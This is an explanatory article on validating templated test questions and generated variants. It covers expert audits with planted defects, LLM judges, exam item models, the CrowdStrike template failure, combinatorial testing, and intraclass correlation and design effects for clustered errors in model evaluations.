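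In the first round, a majority of the experts rejected 15 of the 147 templates that the LLM judges had passed, about one in ten. They rejected none of the three templates on which the judges still disagreed. The judges had helped find things to fix, but their approval was a poor guide to which templates were sound, and Gull and colleagues left the final decision to the experts.

### What the planted defects measured

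Gull and colleagues also tested whether the experts would notice errors. They hid four planted defects among each expert's 30 templates, each a real template with one mistake deliberately written into it. One used a physical constant ten times too large, another converted kilopascals to pascals with a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, and another had a flipped sign. In others, a single printed result was 4% too high. The experts knew that some templates had planted defects, but not which ones.

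Three experts read each of the 20 planted defects and rejected the defect in all 60 readings. The earlier formula for a clean sample puts the highest plausible miss rate at about 4.9%. However, second and third readings of the same defect add less information than new defects would, because an error such as a constant ten times too large is obvious to all three of its readers. Counting each defect once raises the bound to about 13.9%. To bring it below 5% on that count, the experts would have had to catch 59 different defects without a miss.

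The choice between the two figures matters because all three experts had to approve a template. If experts miss defects independently, fewer than one defect in 8,000 would get past all three, even at a 4.9% miss rate. But if they tend to miss the same defects, a panel of three is little better than one person. The true miss rate may be far below 13.9%, but 20 defects are too few to show it.

The experts seem to have found it harder to agree on ordinary faults than on planted ones. All three rejected every planted defect. At least one expert rejected 22 of the real templates, and the reported totals imply that all three rejected six, two rejected nine and only one rejected seven. Some of the lone objections may have been mistaken. Others may have been correct, which would mean the other two experts missed the fault.

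Also, all the planted defects were wrong numbers, and solving a problem by hand is a very good way to find one. In the first round, 45 of the experts' answers differed from the template's, and 44 of those cases ended in a rejection. The planted defects did not test whether experts notice an ambiguous question, a missing assumption or an impossible situation, so neither bound applies to those faults.

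In civil and industrial engineering, the experts approved all 60 of their templates in the first round, 180 approvals in a row. That record alone could mean that the templates were excellent or that the reviewers were careless. But the same six experts rejected the planted defects in all 24 of their readings, which makes carelessness a much less likely explanation.

Certification took six rounds because any template that an expert rejected, or whose code changed, went back to the same three experts. In the fifth round, one of them objected that a template compressed organic compounds at temperatures where they would already have decomposed. All three had approved an earlier version of that template. This was a conditional error because it depended on which substance and temperature the program picked. The authors fixed it by limiting the temperatures.

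### VeRA and the value of a known answer

People wrote EngTrace's templates, but the OpenAI model GPT-5 wrote those in VeRA, the project that turned a question about Alice's apples into a program. VeRA's checks therefore could not rely on an author who understood the problem. For each original problem, GPT-5 produced a specification with three parts: question text with slots, an input generator that picks the values, and an answer program.

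The answer program also checks the values it receives. In the apple problem, it tests again that Alice is giving away fewer apples than she has. If someone later changed the input generator so that it let Alice give away more than she has, the answer program would reject the values and no question would appear.

Cheng and colleagues validated each specification in stages. The code had to run on sampled values, and the input generator had to produce usable values. A language model then checked the finished questions for contradictions and ambiguity. When a specification failed, GPT-5 received an explanation and tried again, up to 20 times for each original problem.

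None of these layers shows that the answer is right. VeRA checked correctness differently in its two modes. The first, VeRA-E (for "equivalent"), keeps the original computation and changes the numbers, names or wording. The original problem has a published answer, so the program can be tested on it. For example, given 5 apples and 2 to give away, it must return 3.

This test is stronger for harder problems. In one original, from a 2024 competition, two particular lines in a triangle meet at a right angle, the circles around and inside the triangle have radii 13 and 6, and the task is to find the product of two sides. The program computes six times the product of the radii, which gives the published answer, 468. A program based on a misread condition or the wrong formula would be very unlikely to return exactly 468. The published answer also came from the competition's organizers, so it did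 not share GPT-5's mistakes.

Matching one known answer still tests the program on only one set of values. Suppose the original problem asks for the area of a square room and a program computes it by squaring the first side. The program will match the published answer but be wrong for every room that is not square. And if the published answer is wrong, a correct program will fail the test and a program with the same mistake will pass.

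The second mode, VeRA-H (for "hardened"), changes the computation to make a harder problem. In the triangle example, GPT-5 replaced the right angle with a 60-degree angle. Nobody had published an answer to that version, so Cheng and colleagues used GPT-5 as an LLM judge to assess the program's answer. The judge saw the question five times, twice with the program's answer and three times with a slightly altered one, in shuffled order. The problem passed if the judge was right at least four times.

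A judge that tossed a coin would reach at least four out of five 19% of the time. GPT-5 did much better. On 50 trial problems with human verdicts, the four-out-of-five rule wrongly accepted one and wrongly rejected three. Requiring five out of five removed the wrong acceptance but raised the wrong rejections to 14. The test is still weaker than checking against a published answer, because the same model wrote the program and judged its result, and could misread a question the same way both times.

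Experts then solved the finished problems themselves. Most of the original problems came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, or from two collections of hard problems, Beyond-AIME and AMO-Bench.

| Original problems | What changed | Problems audited | Accepted at first audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Values and wording | 120 | 120 (100%) |
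| Beyond-AIME | Values and wording | 100 | 100 (100%) |
| AIME 1983–2001 | The computation | 1,321 | 1,043 (79%) |
| AIME 2024, second paper | The computation | 70 | 63 (90%) |
| Beyond-AIME | The computation | 500 | 365 (73%) |
| AMO-Bench | The computation | 244 | 155 (64%) |
| Hardest candidates from the last three sources | The computation | 164 | 107 (65%) |

The experts accepted all 220 problems that kept the original computation, but only 1,733 of the 2,299 that changed it. Beyond-AIME offers the fairest comparison, because both modes started from the same 100 problems. When the program had to match the published answer, VeRA failed to produce a specification that passed all the automatic checks for 11 of the 100, and restated the original problem instead. When a judge's opinion replaced the published answer, VeRA produced five candidates for every problem, and the experts rejected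 27% of them. Requiring a match with the published answer had filtered out failures before the experts saw them. Part of the difference must also come from the task, since a new computation is harder to write correctly than new numbers for an old one.

The experts found three kinds of error in the changed problems. Some answer programs mishandled whole numbers or fractions at the edge of the allowed range. Some questions could be read two ways, but the code computed an answer for only one. In other problems, the values made the problem trivial. Where they could, Cheng and colleagues fixed the code, wording or range of values that caused each error, and raised the number of accepted problems to 2,187, or 95%.

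They concluded that changed problems need an audit before use unless they keep the original computation. The evidence for that exception is good, but the earlier error bounds of 1.4% and 2.0%, which exclude the 11 restated originals, apply to the average over all the programs. They are much weaker evidence about any one program, because experts saw at most two of its variants. A program that was wrong for half of its values would still have a 25% chance of producing two correct variants.

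Nobody audited the largest set, variants of 1,319 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, but Cheng and colleagues offered indirect evidence of its quality. GPT-5 and another strong model both missed 28 of the originals but only 10 of an equal number of variants. When two strong models both miss an easy question, the question or its listed answer is often faulty, so the variants probably had fewer faults than the originals.

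### Item models in examinations

Examination boards faced this problem well before AI developers did. Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, describe the traditional procedure, in which experts write questions one at a time and an independent panel reviews each for accuracy and fairness. Revised questions go back to the panel. This procedure is too slow for on-demand tests, which need a constant supply of new questions because candidates memorise the old ones and pass them on.

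Many test developers therefore write item models, their name for templates. Gierl and Lai, in *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items*, compare an item model to a mould that marks which features of a question may change. According to Tan and colleagues (2025), Gierl and Lai's method is the most widely used for generating questions and is used in medical licensing examinations. A reviewer can examine the item model instead of every question. A reviewer can also reconstruct the model from the finished questions, as Zhang (2016) did in *A Model-Based Method for Content Validation of Automatically Generated Test Items*. If the reconstructed model differs from the one the experts approved, something went wrong after they approved it.

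Questions from a trusted source can still fail as templates. In *Automated Item Generation*, Westacott, Badger and colleagues (2023) took 50 multiple-choice questions from a bank shared by UK medical schools and turned each into an item model, with slots for details such as age, symptoms and test results. They put one variant of each question into each of four exam papers, which 2,218 students sat.

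The researchers had to remove four of the 50 questions. Students' results revealed problems with three, two of which had two correct answers. In the fourth, the slot values made more than one answer correct, and the researchers noticed this only when they reviewed the variants again after the exam. All six researchers had agreed on the slot values, and two of them had looked through 15 variants of each model to choose four for the exam. Nine-member panels had then read the chosen variants to estimate their difficulty.

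Variants with sound answers also differed in difficulty. For 21 of the remaining 46 questions, the share of students who answered correctly differed by at least 15 percentage points between variants. On a question about a patient with kidney stones, the share ranged from 30% to 60%, apparently depending on whether the pain followed the textbook path from loin to groin. Students at each medical school sat only one of the four papers, so differences between schools may explain some of this variation. They are unlikely to explain a 30-point gap, because average scores on the four papers ranged only from 55% to 65%.

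The expert panels expected a gap of just 8 points on the kidney-stone question. They could tell that every variant had the same correct answer, but not how much a small change in wording would matter to a student. An approved item model may therefore guarantee correct answers but not equal difficulty, so a board that wants both has to test difficulty separately.

### When approval carries over to the variants

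Checking a template covers its variants only if nothing rewrites their text afterwards. Gull and colleagues had a language model paraphrase 450 problems from their certified templates. A program rejected any paraphrase that changed a number, a technical symbol or the label of a part, among other things, and 314 passed. Experts then rejected 39 of those, about one in eight, mostly because the model had changed the physics or the quantity to be found by dropping or altering a qualifying word.

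The values need the same attention as the words. EngTrace's templates take physical properties from tables in engineering handbooks and draw new values when a situation falls outside a formula's limits. For example, the template for a falling film of liquid redraws values until the flow is slow and smooth enough for its equation to apply. Because these limits are in the code, the experts could review them too. *EternalMath* (2026), a mathematics test built from research results, describes a similar review of the permitted values before any template produces a problem. The hospital's letter has no such limits. A rule that blocked printing when the [hours] slot was empty would extend the manager's approval to at least that part of the data.

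Approval also applies to only one version of the template. If an office approves a letter template in January and someone tidies it up in March, the January approval doesn't cover the new version. After all 150 of EngTrace's templates had passed, the authors widened the range of values in two of them so that each could produce enough different problems, and sent both back to the experts. They also confirmed that the final code reproduced, character for character, the problems the experts had reviewed.

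Some templates contain more methods of solution than a few variants will show. The storm-water template sometimes describes land with two uses, and the solution then needs an extra step to average their runoff. In 92 of EngTrace's 150 templates, the values could change the method in this way. For 36 of them, the 15 problems used in the final test followed six or more methods, so no expert could have seen them all in the five problems provided. The remaining methods were visible only in the code, which the experts could open but did not have to work through line by line. Reviewers for *Sci-Rho* (2026), a set of science problems with pictures, were asked to verify both the template and problems generated from it. For a template with many methods, the second check works only if someone makes sure the chosen problems cover every method.

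## Checking variants when the template has passed

A conditional error can get through a template check if nobody tries the slot values that trigger it. On 19 July 2024, an error of this kind in an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The company later published a detailed account of the tests that had missed it.

### CrowdStrike's 21st field

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches customers' computers for signs of an attack. To keep up with new methods of attack, the company sends it small files that describe what to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) calls each description a "template instance" of a "template type". The type is a template that defines a list of fields, or slots, and each instance is a variant that fills them with patterns to match.

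CrowdStrike's engineers wrote these variants themselves, and the template had only six. But the reasoning behind the tests would be the same, and have the same gap, if a machine had written thousands.

The template was for attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. Its definition listed 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This was harmless while the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because the software then did not need to read a 21st value.

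All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the template's 21st field. The template also passed a stress test on 5 March 2024, and CrowdStrike released the first variant the same day. Three more followed in April. All four had the wildcard and worked. On 19 July the company released two more, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field. The software looked for a 21st value and read past the end of its list. Because it was running in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed Windows as well. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but could not report until 29 July that about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were online.

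Before the new variants were released, a program called the Content Validator compared them with the template's definition, which listed 21 fields, and found nothing wrong. It did not compare the definition with the code.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) attributes the release of the July variants to the test in March, trust in the validator and the success of the earlier variants. None of this was evidence about a specific pattern in the 21st field. The four successful releases all repeated the same test of that field, so the last three added no new evidence about it.

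CrowdStrike now checks that the code supplies as many values as the definition lists, and it has changed the software so that it cannot read past the end of the list. Automated tests now put a specific pattern in each field of every template type, which would have exposed this error before the template's release. The company also tests every new variant, even if the template has already passed, which protects against errors that nobody thought of when choosing the test cases. It has also begun releasing variants in stages.

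This kind of test has to run the variant in the software that customers use, because comparing it with the definition again would miss the same faults the validator missed. Similarly, someone would have had to put a finished letter in a window envelope and move it around to find the fault in Health NZ Waikato's new format.

### Choosing values for each slot

CrowdStrike did not need a large number of tests to find its error. It needed one with a specific pattern in the right field. A tester can find many such cases by going through the slots and asking which values differ in kind from the ordinary ones. Empty values, the smallest and largest values, and values in an unusual format are good candidates. For the hospital's appointment letter, the list might start like this:

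| Slot | Ordinary value | Values to try | What might go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| [name] | Ana Lee | A single name, a very long name | The greeting is incomplete or runs off the line |
| [clinic] | ear clinic | The Elms | "an appointment at the The Elms" |
| [date] | 14 May | 03/04 | The patient comes on 4 March instead of 3 April |
| [time] | 10:30 | 00:00 | A missing time becomes a midnight appointment |
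| [hours] | 6 | Empty, 0, 1 | "for hours", "for 0 hours", "for 1 hours" |

The first tests should change one slot at a time and leave ordinary values in the others, so that if the letter comes out wrong, the tester knows which value was responsible. Changing every slot at once can also hide a fault. For example, a program that compares fields in order might stop at the first mismatch, so a test with unusual values in all 21 fields might never reach the last one.

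Where a template contains rules, the values should also make the program follow each one. Gull and colleagues did this when choosing 15 problems from each engineering template for their final test. They generated 100 problems per template, grouped them by solution method and answer form, and took one from each group in turn. Even so, 18 of the 150 templates had more than 15 groups, so some were left out.

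### Two slots at a time

Some errors appear only when two particular values occur together. Suppose the hospital also sends the appointment notice as a text message, and its software cuts off everything after 160 characters. For an appointment on 14 May at 10:30 with six hours of fasting, Ana Lee's message fits for both the ear clinic and the diabetes clinic. Maria Gonzalez's message for the ear clinic fits at exactly 160 characters, but her message for the diabetes clinic has 165 and loses the last four digits of the telephone number.

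With two names, two clinics and a fasting slot that is either filled or empty, there are eight possible messages. Four are enough to include every pair of values:

| Test | Name | Clinic | Fasting hours | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana Lee | ear clinic | 6 | 153 | Correct |
| 2 | Ana Lee | diabetes clinic | empty | 157 | "Do not eat for hours" |
| 3 | Maria Gonzalez | ear clinic | empty | 159 | "Do not eat for hours" |
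| 4 | Maria Gonzalez | diabetes clinic | 6 | 165 | Ends with "phone 555" |

Any two columns of the table contain all four possible pairs of values. Software testers call this pairwise testing, the simplest form of *combinatorial testing*. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the same arrangement for three on-off switches. However, no row combines Maria Gonzalez, the diabetes clinic and an empty fasting slot, so the four tests would miss an error that occurs only when all three appear together.

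The number of tests saved grows quickly with the number of slots. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, five components of a computer system, such as the browser and the database, can be combined in 72 ways, but ten tests cover every pair of options for any two components. With 34 on-off settings there are about 17 billion combinations, but 33 tests cover every combination of any three settings.

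In general, the number of tests is roughly proportional to *v*ᵗ × log *n*, where *n* is the number of slots, *v* is the number of values for each, and *t* is the number of slots that the tests must cover together. Adding values therefore increases the number of tests much faster than adding slots does. NIST advises using fewer than about ten values per slot, but says hundreds of slots are no problem.

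The hospital has 50 clinics, so if there were 30 possible appointment times, covering every combination of clinic and time would take at least 1,500 letters. A tester would instead put the clinics into a few groups, such as those that require fasting and those that do not, and test one from each. This works only if the groups are right. CrowdStrike had picked its 12 test cases to represent how customers would use the template, but they left out the one difference that mattered.

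Testers also have to exclude combinations that cannot occur. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) defines the full description of what to test as the slots, their possible values and any constraints between them. A hospital should be careful with such constraints. If the eye clinic doesn't currently require fasting, a tester might exclude that combination, but the clinic could introduce a procedure next month that requires it.

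### How many slots it takes to cause a failure

Whether pairs are enough depends on how real errors behave. Kuhn and colleagues collected studies of software failures and counted how many factors had to take particular values at once to cause each one. The percentages in this table are cumulative:

| Software | One factor | Up to two | Up to three | Factors needed to cover all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
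| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 4 |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 6 |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 6 |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 4 |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 5 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53% | 74% | 5 |

The errors in the aircraft software were planted, and the others had occurred naturally. By this measure, CrowdStrike's error needed only one factor, a specific pattern in the 21st field. Testing each slot in turn would have found it, without testing any pairs.

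NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* concludes that testing all combinations of four to six factors can be "effectively exhaustive", but is not guaranteed to find every defect. Testing only pairs would have missed between 3% and 47% of the failures in the table.

The pattern probably arises because most decisions in a program depend on few variables. Kuhn and colleagues examined 7,685 decision points in aircraft software and found that 74% depended on a single variable and 94% on at most two. They also suspected that testing and use remove the simple errors first, so the errors left in a mature product may take more factors to trigger.

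Later evidence is mixed. *T-Wise Presence Condition Coverage and Sampling for Configurable Systems* (2022) used a list of 75 conditions under which known faults appear in configurable software. Most depended on one setting, and a few on as many as five. But *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) found that faults in train-control software might depend on more factors than earlier studies had suggested, and that testing all combinations of four factors might not give reasonable assurance. That software's behaviour also depends on timing and on the exact values of continuous variables, which a short list of test values represents poorly.

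However well a tester chooses the values, someone still has to know what the correct output is. A test would have made CrowdStrike's error obvious by crashing the computer, but nothing crashes when a letter says "Do not eat for hours". Kuhn and colleagues recommend writing into the program conditions that must always hold, and report that this approach, combined with combinatorial tests, could find 80% to 90% of the errors in smart-card software. The hospital's conditions could be that every text message has at most 160 characters and includes a number before the word "hours". A computer can check both in all 10,000 messages, including those with combinations that no tester chose.

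### Language models and close variants

NIST's evidence comes from conventional programs, in which each decision is a line of code that someone can read. A language model has no such lines, and its failures do not follow the same pattern. In *M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026), four fairly small models answered questions about pictures. The researchers altered each picture in 20 ways, such as blurring it, and the spelling or layout of each question in another 20, then tested all 400 combinations. In one case, a model correctly answered "black" when only the picture was slightly blurred or only the question contained odd characters, but answered "brown" when both were true.

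For three of the models, 21% to 29% of the questions that had passed all 40 single changes failed under at least one combination. These failures were rare enough to be hard to find. In the two Qwen models, fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed, which is fewer than ten of the 400 combinations for an average affected question.

Wan and Wang compared ways of choosing 25 of the 400 combinations. In the Qwen models, they found 53% to 57% of the affected questions with sets that covered every pair of factors, 65% to 68% by testing the strongest changes first, and about 80% by starting with the combinations that had most often made other models fail. For a language model, past failures may therefore be a better guide to testing than coverage of pairs.

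A model can have a high average score and still fail at least one variant of many templates. Gull and colleagues gave 11 models 15 variants of each engineering template. The models' average scores ranged from 81% to 99%, but the share of templates on which a model solved all 15 variants ranged from 31% to 90%. Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and Muse Glimmer 30B, both averaged 96.9%, but one solved all variants of 72% of the templates and the other solved all variants of 81%.

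Experts who read a selection of wrong answers from four models attributed most of them to calculation slips. Few of the models' failures overall were due to a complete inability to solve a type of problem, since no model failed all 15 variants of more than five templates. Changes in solution method do not fully explain the failures, because the five best models each solved some variants and failed others on 7% to 34% of the 58 templates whose variants all use one method.

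The strongest current models have the same weakness on much easier questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 136 families of four closely related questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required four correct answers in a row to all four questions in a family, the average for those models fell to 85.8%.

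| Model | Correct on one try | All four questions correct, four times each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Some drop is inevitable, because the stricter test requires 16 correct answers. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, it would have passed only about 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶). It did better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions. The absolute rates also understate performance in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly.

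The more useful result for an auditor is that, among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had only one troublesome question. The model answered the other three correctly on all six runs, so someone who tried one question from such a family would have had a three in four chance of picking one that the model always got right. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model missed the detail that mattered, either answering a familiar version of the question or accepting a false premise.

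Different models also tended to fail on the same questions. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although people had checked that it was clear and had a correct answer. These studies all tested question answering, which is a different task from rewording letters. But a model that rewords 10,000 letters also processes thousands of nearly identical inputs, so a few good letters are weak evidence that the rest will be as good.

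### Proving the generator correct or checking each output

Computer scientists have long faced a similar choice with compilers, which translate code written by people into instructions for a processor. One option is to prove that the compiler is correct, as Leroy did in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* for CompCert, a compiler for a large part of the programming language C. The proof shows that every program translated with CompCert keeps its original meaning.

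The other option is to check each translation after the compiler has made it. *Translation Validation*, by Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, proposes following every compiler run with an automatic check that the output correctly implements the source. *Translation Validation for Synchronous Languages*, by Pnueli, Shtrichman and Siegel, gives as one advantage that this approach does not "freeze" the design of the translator. A proof applies to one version of a compiler, so a change to the code may require a new proof, but the same check of the output still works after the change.

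A teaching presentation, Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*, adds that the checker may not need to know how the compiler works. If the output fails the check, the system stops. But someone has to prove that the checker itself is correct. The method is most clearly worthwhile when checking a translation is easier than making it. *Translation Validation: From SIGNAL to C* notes that the check has to work out what the translator did, so it gets harder as translators become more sophisticated.

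The first option suits code that copies database values into a letter, because the code is short, it does the same thing every time, and a programmer can read all of it. A full mathematical proof would be excessive for most offices, but a careful review and a set of tests serve the same purpose until someone changes the code.

A language model that rewords the letter needs the second option. Nobody can read its rules, its supplier may replace it, and it can produce different text from identical input. Wan and Wang set their models to always choose the most likely next word, which should make answers repeatable. When they reran the Qwen models' failures, about 10% did not recur. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model answered correctly on some runs and wrongly on others.

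The hospital therefore has to check the actual text a patient will receive, then save that text for sending. If its system had the model generate a new letter at the time of posting, the check would apply to a letter that nobody received.

Checking a reworded letter is harder than checking a compiled program, because there is no exact definition of when two letters say the same thing. An automated check can confirm that the date, time, telephone number and fasting period are unchanged, but it may miss a change from "do not eat" to "try not to eat". The program that Gull and colleagues used to filter paraphrases also let through some with altered qualifying words.

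Unlike a compiler that has to stop when a check fails, the hospital can fall back on the wording that the manager approved. If a reworded letter fails, the system can fill the original template with the same values, check those values and send that letter instead. A false alarm then only means that the patient gets a less personal letter, so the hospital can make the checks strict.

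## Measuring how strongly errors are shared

Suppose a language model rewords letters from 20 templates, and an auditor reads ten letters from each. The auditor has 200 pieces of evidence if each letter is right or wrong independently, but only 20 if all the letters from a template are right or wrong together. The auditor can use a pilot to estimate where the letters lie between these extremes.

### From a correlation to a sample size

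Score each letter 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The scores vary partly because some templates have higher error rates than others, and partly because letters from the same template can differ. The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), is the share of the variance that comes from differences between templates:

ρ = variance between templates / (variance between templates + variance within templates)

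ρ is 1 if the only errors are wrong telephone numbers in the fixed text of some templates, and 0 if the only errors are dates that a receptionist mistyped at random.

The *design effect* turns this correlation into a loss of precision. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who compared the variance of an estimate from a grouped sample with its variance in a simple random sample of the same size. When the sample contains *m* items from each family, the ratio is:

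design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Each letter in the sample shares its template with *m* − 1 others, and each of those adds ρ times the variance of one letter. Dividing the number of letters by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent letters that would provide as much information.

If ρ is 0.3, the design effect for the auditor's sample is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 200 letters are equivalent to 200 / 3.7 = 54 independent ones. Reading more letters from the same templates would hardly help. If the auditor read 100 from each template, the resulting 2,000 letters would be equivalent to only 65 independent ones. The items in a family cannot be equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent ones, however many there are, so the limit here is 3.3 letters per template. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez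 (2025) point out the same limit for repeated verdicts on a single item.

Confidence intervals widen with the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 3.7 makes them almost twice as wide. The error bound for VeRA is 1.4% when ρ = 0 and 2.0% when ρ = 1.

A small ρ can still matter if the families are large, so a published ρ is of little use without the family size. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, as families of about 859 questions each. It measures how much the gap between two models depends on the subject. Across nine pairs of models, the median ρ was only 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.88. For one pair, ρ was about 0.036 and the design effect was 31.5.

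### Estimating ρ from a pilot

A pilot needs at least two checked variants from each of a number of templates, because a single variant cannot show whether its siblings have the same fault. Call the number of templates *k*, the error rate among the checked variants of one template *pᵢ*, and the overall error rate *p*. The usual estimate compares two quantities:

- *B* = *m* × Σ(*pᵢ* − *p*)² / (*k* − 1), which measures how far templates differ from one another
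- *W* = *m* × Σ*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) / (*k*(*m* − 1)), which measures how far variants of the same template differ

The estimate is ρ = (*B* − *W*) / (*B* + (*m* − 1)*W*). Here are two invented pilots, each with five variants of 20 templates and ten errors in all:

| | Errors concentrated | Errors spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Templates with no errors | 17 | 10 |
| Templates with one error | 1 | 10 |
| Templates with four errors | 1 | 0 |
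| Templates with five errors | 1 | 0 |
| Error rate | 10% | 10% |
| *B* | 0.389 | 0.053 |
| *W* | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| Estimated ρ | 0.79 | −0.10 |
| Design effect | 4.1 | 1 |
| Effective sample size | 24 | 100 |

The estimate in the last column is negative because the errors happen to be spread more evenly than chance would usually produce. Analysts commonly treat negative estimates as zero.

The estimate of 0.79 is much less certain than it looks, because it depends almost entirely on two bad templates. Without them, the other 18 would have given an estimate of exactly zero. A bootstrap would show this uncertainty by drawing 20 templates at random from the pilot, with repeats allowed, recalculating ρ, and doing this thousands of times. About 12% of the draws would contain neither bad template, so a 95% interval for ρ would reach down to zero. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) also warns that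 the width of an interval for an intraclass correlation depends heavily on the sample size.

Comparing the estimate with the error rates of individual templates is also a useful check. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 5,180 questions generated from 118 maintenance rules, about 44 per rule, and reported a ρ of 0.896 for whether a model answered correctly, with an effective sample size of about 130. With a correlation that high, a model would get all or none of the questions right for most rules, but this happened in only 7.3% of the combinations of rule and model.

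Their confidence intervals calculated by rule were 3.2 times as wide as those calculated by question. This implies a design effect of about 10 (3.2²), a ρ of about 0.2 and an effective sample of about 500. The reported figure may be the correlation for a rule's average score, which is always higher than the correlation for single questions. Statistical software often prints the two together, but only the correlation for single questions belongs in the design effect formula.

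### Eight answers worth fewer than two

The items in a family can also be a model's answers to the same problem, rather than variants of a written template. In a common way of training language models, a model answers a problem several times, a grader scores each answer, and the training favours answers that scored above the group's average. Averaging over the group should reduce the effect of the grader's occasional mistakes, but only if the mistakes are independent.

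Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, tested this by having a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answer each of 24,998 mathematics problems eight times. Rule-based graders compared every final answer with a stored one. The strictest required an exact match, and the most lenient accepted equivalents such as a decimal for a percentage. The correlation between the grader's errors within a group of eight answers to the same problem was 0.530, with a 95% interval from 0.500 to 0.560. The design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.53 = 4.71, so eight answers are worth about 1.7 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of answers to the same problem would be worth only 1.9.

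The correlation depended strongly on the form of the answer:

| Form of the answer | Groups | ρ | Effective answers out of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit label | 2,444 | 0.00 | 8.0 |
| Degree or percent sign | 109 | 0.00 | 8.0 |
| Trailing space | 1,723 | 0.09 | 4.8 |
| Small number | 8,648 | 0.38 | 2.2 |
| Fraction | 3,826 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Other symbolic expression | 7,550 | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| Large number | 243 | 0.66 | 1.4 |
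| Interval or ordered list | 147 | 0.66 | 1.4 |
| Radical, such as √2 | 270 | 0.69 | 1.4 |

The near-zero ρ for answers with unit labels means that an auditor can infer little about the other seven from a mistake on one, but the grader can still be wrong often. In a human-checked sample that Xin had chosen partly for disagreements between graders, the exact-match grader judged only 60% of these answers correctly. An auditor who measured ρ on one kind of error should therefore not reuse it for another.

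Estimates for rare forms were unstable. For the large-numbers form, ρ was 0.0 after 29 groups and 0.660 after 243, so Xin reports no form with fewer than 100 groups. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, had a higher overall correlation of 0.657. That run covered only 6,500 groups, and the larger model was also compressed, so the comparison does not show that size caused the increase.

A more basic uncertainty is what the 0.530 measures. Xin calculated it from the graders' verdicts and the stored answers, without human labels, and does not say which verdicts count as errors. If correct rejections of wrong answers count, the figure partly reflects how often the model solves each problem.

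### Shared flaws and differences in difficulty

Xin also cautions that differences in difficulty between problems can produce the same correlation. Suppose the answers to half of the problems are hard to grade, and the grader has an independent 50% chance of erring on each one. It never errs on the rest. Within a given problem, one mistake doesn't make another more likely, but ρ across all the problems is still 0.33 because the errors all fall in half of them.

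The cause of shared errors doesn't affect the precision of an overall error rate, because eight answers to one problem carry less information than eight independent answers in either case, but it does matter for repairs. If the grader cannot read a certain way of writing fractions, a programmer can remove many errors at once by fixing the code, but there may be no single fault to fix if some answers are just harder to grade.

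To separate the two causes, a researcher could have people label the answers, sort the problems by how often the grader errs on them, and recalculate ρ among problems of similar difficulty. Any remaining correlation would need another explanation. A more direct experiment would change only how the answer is written, keeping the problem and the answer's value the same. If the grader accepted 0.5 but rejected 1/2 for the same problem, difficulty could not be the reason.

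Zhang and Martinez partly did this with language models as graders. They had seven models judge each of up to 250 answers ten times, and calculated ρ separately for answers that people had labelled correct and incorrect, so that the difference between those two kinds of answer could not inflate it. On the easier of their two sets of answers, ρ was still between 0.50 and 0.93. They then had the models rate how difficult each answer was to judge, and these ratings accounted for between 0% and 35% of the excess variance. Because the ratings were only weakly related to the models' actual errors, a better measure of difficulty might explain more.

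### Error bars for grouped questions

Language model developers used to report test scores without error bars, or with error bars that treated every question as independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, borrowed the *clustered standard error* from the social sciences to correct for questions that come in groups. The analyst subtracts the overall average from each score, adds up the differences within each group, squares each group's total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of questions. This method does not require a separate estimate of ρ.

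In the pilot with concentrated errors, the template with five errors has a total of 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, and the template with four has 5 × 0.7 = 3.5. The other 18 have totals of 0.5 or −0.5. The squares of these totals add up to 37, so the standard error is √37 / 100, or 6.1 percentage points, compared with 3.0 from the ordinary formula.

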